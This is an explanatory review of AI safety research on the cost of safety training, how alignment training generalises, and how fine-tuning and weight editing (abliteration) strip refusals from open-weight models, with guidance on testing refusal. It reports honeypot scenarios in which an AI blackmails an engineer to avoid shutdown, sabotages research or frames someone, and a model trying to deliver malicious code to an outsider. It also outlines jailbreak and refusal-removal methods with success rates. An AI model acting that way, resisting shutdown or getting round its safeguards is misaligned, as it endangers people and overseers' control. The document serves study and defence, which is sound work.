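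Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. This loss can be large in models trained to reason at length. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model, on three safety datasets. Training on each dataset raised the share of safe answers on their main tests from 38.3% to at least 98.4%, but average accuracy on science, mathematics and general knowledge fell sharply.

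| Safety dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after training on rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed reasoning and a refusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning about written policies | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| Structured assessment of harm | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the style of the training text, which other models had written. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words, then trained it on the new versions, keeping the original wherever the rewrite was rambling or included comments on the task. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but with the short refusals it reduced the share of safe answers from 99.5% to 96.3%.

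They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which supports the view that the knowledge is already there.

Part of the lost accuracy may be over-refusal. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would make refusals of school mathematics problems, like those in Xue and colleagues' experiment, look like a collapse in mathematical ability. Checking how many of the wrong answers were refusals would show how much of the loss is over-refusal.

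SRG appears to cause no such loss, but Wang and colleagues compared it with refusal training and started from models with no earlier training in long reasoning. Xie and colleagues started from a model that already had this skill, so a developer adding safety to a finished reasoning model should expect a result closer to theirs.

### Teaching principles and character

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in situations far from its training examples. Their tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and can blackmail him to prevent it. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Nobody asks the model to do any of this, so the tests measure how well good behaviour generalises more than refusal.

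The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing. For a second version, they told the model writing the examples to think about ethics and transparency, then removed that instruction before training. The resulting answers explained why the harmful action was wrong. In a third dataset, the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, with no tools and no temptation to act wrongly itself.

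| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful choices in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. Its quality mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

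Training on advice also did better on a separate automated audit, which looks for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem after Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

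Kutasov and colleagues think training on the test fixed only a symptom. In their view, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model trained on examples of declining to blackmail someone could learn only a narrow rule about blackmail, whereas an explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to other cases of coercion.

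A model trained on thousands of artificial dilemmas may instead learn to recognise artificial dilemmas. It would then improve on honeypots but not elsewhere, which is the pattern the researchers found. The advice data is less open to this objection because it looks so different from the test.

They also tried to change how the model expects AI to behave, by training it before any chat training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well. None of these texts were written to resemble the honeypots. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

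Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that training a model on documents describing its intended behaviour can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions. The same examples can therefore generalise in different ways, and developers may have more control over this before fine-tuning than during it.

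### Does alignment training generalise well or poorly?

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and it now spends more time investigating misbehaviour and predicting the effects of training.

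The two assessments are mostly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and recommended the ones that worked best, but some of their attempts generalised badly. If most of a company's attempts fail and a few succeed, it could truthfully publish both assessments. The experiments also covered a limited set of failures in older models, while Lindsey had several later incidents to consider.

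One of those incidents limits how much we should infer from the honeypot results. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. If that includes Mythos 5, techniques that nearly eliminated blackmail in short fictional scenarios did not stop the model from trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider in most of AISI's simulations, which were long technical tasks.

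Kutasov and colleagues present training on Claude's character as one of the things that generalise, but Lindsey doubts that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues' own results give reason for caution, because models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Opus 4.5. Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what to expect in untested settings, though *Teaching Claude Why* is more useful for choosing which training to try.

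### When a held-out attack is not really unfamiliar

A held-out attack is kept out of the training data, but it may still resemble that data or another attack in the same test. Self Cipher relies largely on role play despite its name, so it is probably similar to the role-play prompts in Wang and colleagues' test. SRG blocked nearly all attacks of both kinds but did much less well against persuasion and past-tense prompts. The test's four attacks are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, and averaging the results obscures the 44% on persuasion.

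The starting model may also already resist the attack being tested. In the comparison with LAT and RR, Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with only 2% of the role-play attacks and none of the Self Cipher attacks before any of the extra training, possibly because Meta's safety training had covered something similar. These rates left almost no room for the new methods to show an improvement on those two attacks.

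A test can influence a defence even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Wang and colleagues tested SRG against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. The attack succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B model and 58% against the 70B model. After reading the successful attacks, the researchers noticed that most relied on invented roles or scenarios. They added a guideline about such framing to the prompt, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. The same guideline did not help the refusal-trained 8B model, and it reduced the rate for the refusal-trained 70B model only from 94% to 84%. SRG models can evidently make good use of a new instruction, but the researchers wrote this one in response to PAIR, so the lower rates don't show how well SRG would resist other attacks.

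Repeatedly choosing between training methods by their honeypot scores also leaks information about the honeypots, though more slowly. Anyone who tries dozens of datasets and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted the method to the honeypots, which is why Kutasov and colleagues' separate audits matter.

Optimising for benchmarks can produce fixes that generalise beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including jailbreaks, by improving scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have ruled out some of the narrowest solutions. But all ten failures were already well understood, so the results are weaker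 evidence about failures that nobody has yet described.

A model's results can differ widely even between ordinary safety tests. Xie and colleagues trained a model on structured assessments of harm, and it gave safe answers to an average of 98.4% of prompts across three public tests. On a fourth test, BeaverTails, where a different model judged the answers, it gave harmful answers to 40% of prompts.

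## What happens to refusal when someone else changes the weights?

A developer can choose any of these training methods for its own model but has little control over an open-weight model after release. One person might fine-tune the model on a firm's customer emails and weaken refusal without noticing, while another might deliberately remove refusal altogether. In both cases, the modified model answers more harmful requests than the original did. The remedies differ because only the person who weakened refusal by accident would want help keeping it intact.

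### Accidental loss

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on harmless data can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. Some of their training data came from Alpaca and similar public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers.

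The test used 330 harmful instructions covering 11 types of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it excludes answers that were only partly harmful. After training on Alpaca, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 (from 1 answer to 53) and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The training objective helps to explain the loss. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

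$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Each of the m training examples consists of a user's message u_i, the background instructions s_i that come before it, and the desired answer a_i. If every example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer, the sum does not depend on how the model treats harmful requests. But the same weights handle both kinds of request, so a change that improves the helpful answers can also alter the refusals.

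Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against that training. Refusal would also be especially easy to lose if, as the theory of shallow alignment holds, it depends mainly on the first few words of an answer, because nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca begins by helping.

Someone who modifies a model could easily fail to notice that it now refuses less often. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students and assumes the original safety training will carry over. The tutor could do well in every lesson the company tests and still answer dangerous questions that the company never thought to ask.

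### How much accidental loss is avoidable

The damage depends partly on which harmless examples a modifier uses. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched ordinary training sets for the examples that most resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. Llama 2 7B Chat answered more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 of these examples, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 chosen at random. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems, so a person reading the data would have little reason to remove them.

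Minseon Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% in Llama models, and kept the benefits of fine-tuning, by choosing a better learning rate (which controls the size of each weight change), batch size and number of training steps. They counted unsafe answers by searching for keywords, which can mistake an answer that opens with a warning for a refusal, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 5%.

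Qi, Panda and colleagues, who proposed the theory of shallow alignment, also designed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the first few tokens of each answer close to what the original model would have written. This loss preserved refusal far better than ordinary fine-tuning and had little effect on what the model learned from harmless data. This result further supports their theory.

Accidental loss of refusal therefore looks common but largely avoidable, at least in the Llama models that most of these experiments used. The evidence for newer models is thinner. Another team made s1.1-7B, the reasoning model in Xie and colleagues' study, by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's chat models on about 1,000 worked problems. Its low rate of safe answers before Xie and colleagues' safety training suggests that the earlier fine-tuning weakened refusal, but measuring how much would require a matching score for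 the original model.

None of these precautions helps against a modifier who wants the model to comply, because that person can simply leave them out.

### Deliberate removal

The same 2023 experiments showed that refusal could be removed deliberately with little effort. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and to about 80% with 100 examples. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe.

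The models also answered kinds of harmful requests that were not among the ten examples. Harmful training can generalise from far fewer examples than refusal training seems to need, probably because the model already has the relevant knowledge and follows instructions, so it only has to stop refusing.

A much larger model costs more to alter, but not prohibitively so. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They tried each method 50 times in a simulated setting, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results for each one.

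| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | The same method against Claude, through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story for the request | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | The service does not allow it |
| Editing the weights to remove refusal | 100% | Customers cannot reach the weights |

Only the last method changes the model itself. It belongs to a class of techniques called abliteration, which grew out of the discovery of the refusal direction.

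The 100% comes from a fairly small test. If a model complies in 50 out of 50 independent runs, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. In a separate test with a range of clearly harmful requests, the edited model refused between 2% and 12%, down from more than 90% before the edit. "Full compliance" is therefore accurate for the simulated attacks but slightly too strong for harmful requests in general. The model's score on science questions did not fall after the edit.

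Vonk reports that the edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Running GLM-5.3 also requires data-centre hardware, so a laptop is not enough, but many companies and criminal groups could afford to rent it.

### What the edited model can do

How much the loss of refusal matters depends on what the model was refusing to do. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, did so in 56 of 410. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%.

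CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a different scoring method and found a wider gap. According to Vonk, CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, and on the same browser benchmark it scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best US model at 100%. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on cyber tasks, but also called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work to date.

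Vonk points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous. Anthropic's conclusions should therefore be checked against those of CAISI, which makes more modest claims about the model's ability but agrees that it is the highest yet for an open-weight model. Anthropic's commercial interest is not a reason to doubt that refusal was removed, because other people posted modified versions within days of the release.

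Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety testing and make the model harder to misuse. Anthropic still describes the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards". Both accounts can be true if the safeguards worked on plain requests but were easy to remove. The refusal rate of more than 90% before the edit is consistent with that explanation.

So far there is little public evidence of serious damage. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware.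 By contrast, a provider such as Anthropic can at least search its own records for misuse.

### The number of modified models

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one instead of modifying it themselves. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Some uploaders advertise versions of recent large models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, and a few market them for cyberattacks. One uploader claims that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, within the range that Anthropic measured for its own edited version.

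The figure of 6,500 is a count of uploads and only a rough guide to the risk. It may include several copies of one model in different file formats, and many small models that could not do much harm. It leaves out modified models that are untagged, shared elsewhere or kept private, and it does not measure how often people download or use the models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so the tagged models are at most about 0.3% of the total.

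Customers can also pay to use a modified model on someone else's computers, so they don't need their own data-centre hardware. One company's product page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers an abliterated GLM-5.3 as an online service. Such a company could still keep records and close accounts, as Anthropic can, but nobody can do that for a model people have downloaded.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution makes it easier for everyone else. The risk added by a ready-made model therefore depends on who uses it. It saves a skilled group perhaps a few thousand dollars and some time, but it gives people who could never have edited the weights a capability they would otherwise lack.

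### Testing the worst case before release

If a modifier can remove refusal so cheaply, a developer learns little about the risks of releasing a model by measuring how often the original refuses. It can ask instead how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a capable modifier. One way to write this is:

$$\text{worst case}=\max_{\theta'\in M(B)}C(\theta')$$

C(θ′) is how well a model with weights θ′ performs some harmful task when it attempts it. M(B) is the set of weights that a modifier could reach from the released ones with a budget B of money, data and skill. The expression does not include the model's original refusal rate.

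OpenAI tried to estimate this for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, a method that *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges like the one in AISI's test.

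The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that did not reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This test is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But it can only set a lower limit on the worst case, because OpenAI's researchers searched only part of M(B). Another team might find a more effective modification, especially with methods or data developed after the test. The developer cannot take the weights back if that happens.

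The comparison with other open-weight models has a different problem. If every developer judges a release by how much it adds to what people can already download, each release can add a small amount and pass, and the total increase over ten releases may be large. OpenAI's other comparison, with a fixed level of capability, avoids this problem. Still, it makes sense to ask what a release adds, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available.

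The GLM-5.3 study makes a similar estimate for another company's model, though it came a month after the weights became public. Anthropic removed the model's refusals but did not try to train it to be better at attacks, so the most dangerous version of GLM-5.3 may be more capable than the one Anthropic tested.

### Hiding a capability and never teaching it

Refusal training makes a model decline to use an ability it still has. A modifier who removes refusal can use that ability at once, which is why ten examples can be enough to make the model comply.

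Removing refusal cannot give a model knowledge it never learned. Whoever modifies the model would have to teach it that knowledge, which requires suitable training material, the expertise to recognise that material, and enough computing power to train on it. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the pretraining data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

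The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models could use the relevant text when the researchers put it in the prompt. A modified agent with web access might therefore find and use much of what was filtered out, provided the information is online and the model has the general ability to understand it. Filtering protects best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find.

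Cyberattacks fit that description less well than biological weapons do. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The filtered model thus failed twice as many tasks as it would have without filtering, but it kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because attacking software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot could remove examples of attacks without harming the product much, but removing the ability to understand code and find bugs would have ruined it. In biology, by contrast, a developer can leave out a few narrow topics and still have a useful general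 model.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version on offer. If whoever made that version only removed refusal, its users should get something like the 81% model. They would need further training to recover the rest, and the success of filtering in this case depends on how much training that takes. *Deep Ignorance* gives grounds for optimism about narrow factual knowledge, but a model that is already good at programming might learn to attack software from far fewer than 300 million tokens.

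### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, which is the most expensive stage, and developers cannot apply it to a model they have already trained. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model hard to modify for harmful purposes. The developer simulates modifications during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe after them:

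$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\bigr]$$

A is a simulated modification, such as some fine-tuning steps on harmful data, and A(θ) is the weights it produces. 𝔼 is the average over the simulated modifications. L_harm is high when the modified model is good at harmful tasks, and L_useful is high when the unmodified model is bad at ordinary tasks. γ sets the balance between L_harm and L_useful.

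Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their protected models lost some general ability but withstood hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning that quickly undid earlier safeguards.

Later work showed that the original tests had overstated the durability of this method and of another that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. In some cases it was enough to shuffle the training data or repeat the attack with a different random seed.

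Training against simulated attacks raises the same generalisation problem for modifications as safety fine-tuning does for requests. The simulated attacks are a training distribution, and a model can learn to withstand them but still fail against similar ones. Modifiers also have an advantage over ordinary users of jailbreaks, because they have the weights on their own computers, where nobody can see their attempts or limit the number. If a safeguard survives 99 attempts and fails on the hundredth, the failure is permanent because the modifier can share the modified weights.

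According to Gomes's summary, the UK AI Security Institute also judged in 2025 that methods for preventing tampering were still inadequate, and that a modifier could remove safeguards within minutes using a few dozen training examples. Filtering is currently better supported by evidence, but only for knowledge that a developer can do without.

A developer can combine the two approaches, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend layers of protection because filtered models can still use what they read.

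### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Gomes objects that restricting open weights would leave much of this problem in place, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models. The 2023 experiment supports this objection, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed more refusals from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo than from the open-weight Llama 2.

OpenAI could not have relied on screening the training data for harmful content. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and only encouraged the model to put obedience first. After training on them, both models would answer almost any harmful instruction. Screening would also not prevent accidental loss of refusal, because the data that cause it are harmless.

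As the objection says, keeping weights secret does not by itself protect refusal, but closed and open weights are still not equivalent. A company that runs the fine-tuning can use a loss that protects the first words of each answer, mix in refusals, test the customer's model before switching it on, and put filters around it afterwards. Anthropic, for instance, checks customers' requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work, as Newsroom America (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing, so OpenAI could improve its service for every customer. Meta could improve only its next release, since other people already had copies of Llama 2 on their computers.

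One experiment on a model from 2023 also shows little about what fine-tuning services allow today. A fair test would try to fine-tune a current open-weight model and a current closed one on the same harmful data, with all of the closed model provider's checks in place, and compare how many harmful answers a user could get from each.

Gomes's second argument does not depend on fine-tuning services. Most countries cannot train their own leading models, but they can adapt open-weight ones to local languages and needs. If governments restricted these models, some users would turn to foreign providers or unofficial copies, which have even less oversight. This is a serious drawback of restriction, but it applies to open-weight models in general. A hospital or ministry that wants a model in its own language has no obvious need for one that answers every harmful request.

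### Legitimate uses of unrestricted models

People who remove refusals say that much of the demand is innocent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them and regards safety training as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The company that sells access to an abliterated GLM-5.3 lists its intended customers as security testers, trust and safety teams, machine learning researchers, defence and government users, and people who need synthetic training data.

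These uses are plausible. A security team may need a working attack to test whether its systems would stop it, and a moderation team may need examples of abuse to train a filter. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models are effective tools for defenders looking for vulnerabilities. Over-refusal adds to the demand for unrestricted models, because a model that refuses to explain how to stop a computer program will also frustrate people with more sensitive but equally lawful questions.

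Safety researchers use such models themselves, as Kumar and colleagues, Krasnodębska and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues all did in the experiments described earlier.

But these examples show only that legitimate uses exist. People who make the tools claim that such uses make up most of the demand, which neither download counts nor a seller's customer list can confirm. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and notes that the person who releases a model loses control of it. A defender who needs one unrestricted model for a contained test also does not need everyone to have it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues.

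Vetting also has drawbacks, because the developer decides who counts as a defender, and a small security firm or a researcher abroad may never get access. Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker about feeling torn over unrestricted models. According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Someone modifying a model might, for example, train it to help with authorised security testing but keep its refusals on weapons and abuse. The experiment with matched prompts on political persuasion suggests that a model can learn such distinctions. A distinction that depends on who is asking would be harder to teach, because an attacker can claim to be a tester, and some kind of cover story already worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts.

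## How can a modifier test whether refusal has survived?

Someone who adapts an open-weight model for an honest purpose, such as customer support or authorised security testing, needs to know how much the change has weakened its refusals. The usual method is to send the same requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. Errors at any step can hide a loss of refusal or suggest one that hasn't happened.

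### Start with the original model

The modifier first runs the whole test on the original model, because a result for the fine-tuned model alone can mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on school mathematics. The share of requests that received harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3 4B and rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, fine-tuning made Qwen much safer and Llama slightly less safe, but someone who saw only the final rates might think it had harmed Qwen more.

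The original and modified models should run on the same hardware and software. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) reran the original model for each block of experiments, and its score on ordinary tasks varied from 6.29 to 6.35 out of 7 between set-ups. A modifier who ran the two models on different set-ups and didn't know about this variation could mistake it for an effect of fine-tuning.

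### Choose harmful requests and matched harmless ones

The harmful requests should come from more than one source. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. A modifier who used only one of these sets could have confidently concluded that the training made the model safer, or less safe, depending on the set.

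Each harmful request also needs a matched harmless one, like the pairs in *Safety for Whom?*. If the model refuses more of both, it has probably become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm.

Public test requests may have leaked into the original model's training data or the modifier's own. A typical sign is a near-perfect score on the public requests and a worse score on new requests of the same kind. Nikkumbh and colleagues used MinHash, a technique for finding near-identical texts, to check for overlap between their training and task-test instructions. A modifier can run the same check on its own data but usually can't inspect the original developer's, so some of the test requests should be new.

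New requests also help when scores on the old ones are clustered near 100%. Safety fell by 8.3 percentage points from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model on Deniz and colleagues' new prompts, but by only 1.1 points on fixed tests.

### Add shifts that the fine-tuning data lack

Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then used Qwen3Guard, an automatic grader, to flag harmful answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they left Korean out of the training data. An English-only check would have missed the problem, and so would a check of only the training languages when Korean was left out. The researchers recommend testing every language the product will serve.

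Rewording, encoding, long conversations and tool use each count as a shift only if the fine-tuning data lack them. For example, if the modifier mixed in refusals of past-tense requests, a past-tense test no longer measures generalisation to a new form. One way to avoid testing only prompts that resemble the training examples is to use Wang's design, which picks test prompts at varied distances from those examples.

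*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* recommends pairing multiple-choice safety tests with open-ended questions, because choosing the correct letter mainly shows that the model knows the answer and doesn't predict whether it would refuse to explain it.

### Sample repeatedly

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the temperature setting controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting.

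An average can hide this. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings for Llama 2, the success rate of a single try stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose much more, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they sent plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The 83% overstates the danger because the set included the question about dating apps, but repetition does make at least one success more likely.

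Fine-tuning also involves randomness. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained the same small Llama model on the same data with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests the resulting models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A modifier who releases one model can test that model thoroughly, but needs to test again after retraining with a new seed. Anyone who wants to call a dataset or a training recipe safe needs to test models from several training runs.

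### Grade harm as well as refusal

A model can avoid harm without refusing, for example by answering with general safety advice. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a refusal classifier with Llama Guard 3 on 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no explicit refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe. A modifier who counts only refusals would record those answers as failures.

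If a modifier measures only harm, a model that has lost the ability to answer properly can be scored as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on a science quiz with one-letter answers, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When they read the output of one such model, they found mostly single letters, many of which Llama Guard had wrongly labelled unsafe. They suggest also measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Reading a few dozen answers would reveal the same fault.

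Fine-tuning can change the grader's error rates simply by changing how the model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail on 50% of requests and a grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the grader catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones for the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second. If people have labelled enough answers to estimate these error rates, rearranging the earlier formula recovers the true rate α from the measured rate m:

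$$\alpha=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The modifier has to estimate TPR and FPR separately for the original and the fine-tuned model, using both answers the grader passed and answers it flagged.

The Korean result shows how large the error can be. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the grader's 14.1. An author who also read some of the answers detected no rise. On harmless Korean prompts, the grader also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's answers. Scoring answers to harmless prompts with the same grader is an easy check for this problem, although some of the extra flags could be correct.

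Jailbreaks are even harder to grade. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed with the grader on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did little better than chance on average. These were difficult cases, because the study excluded every answer the first grader had marked as harmless, so graders may still be useful on plain refusals. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts can appear to succeed just because the grader wrongly marks some of the answers as harmful.

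### Record the settings

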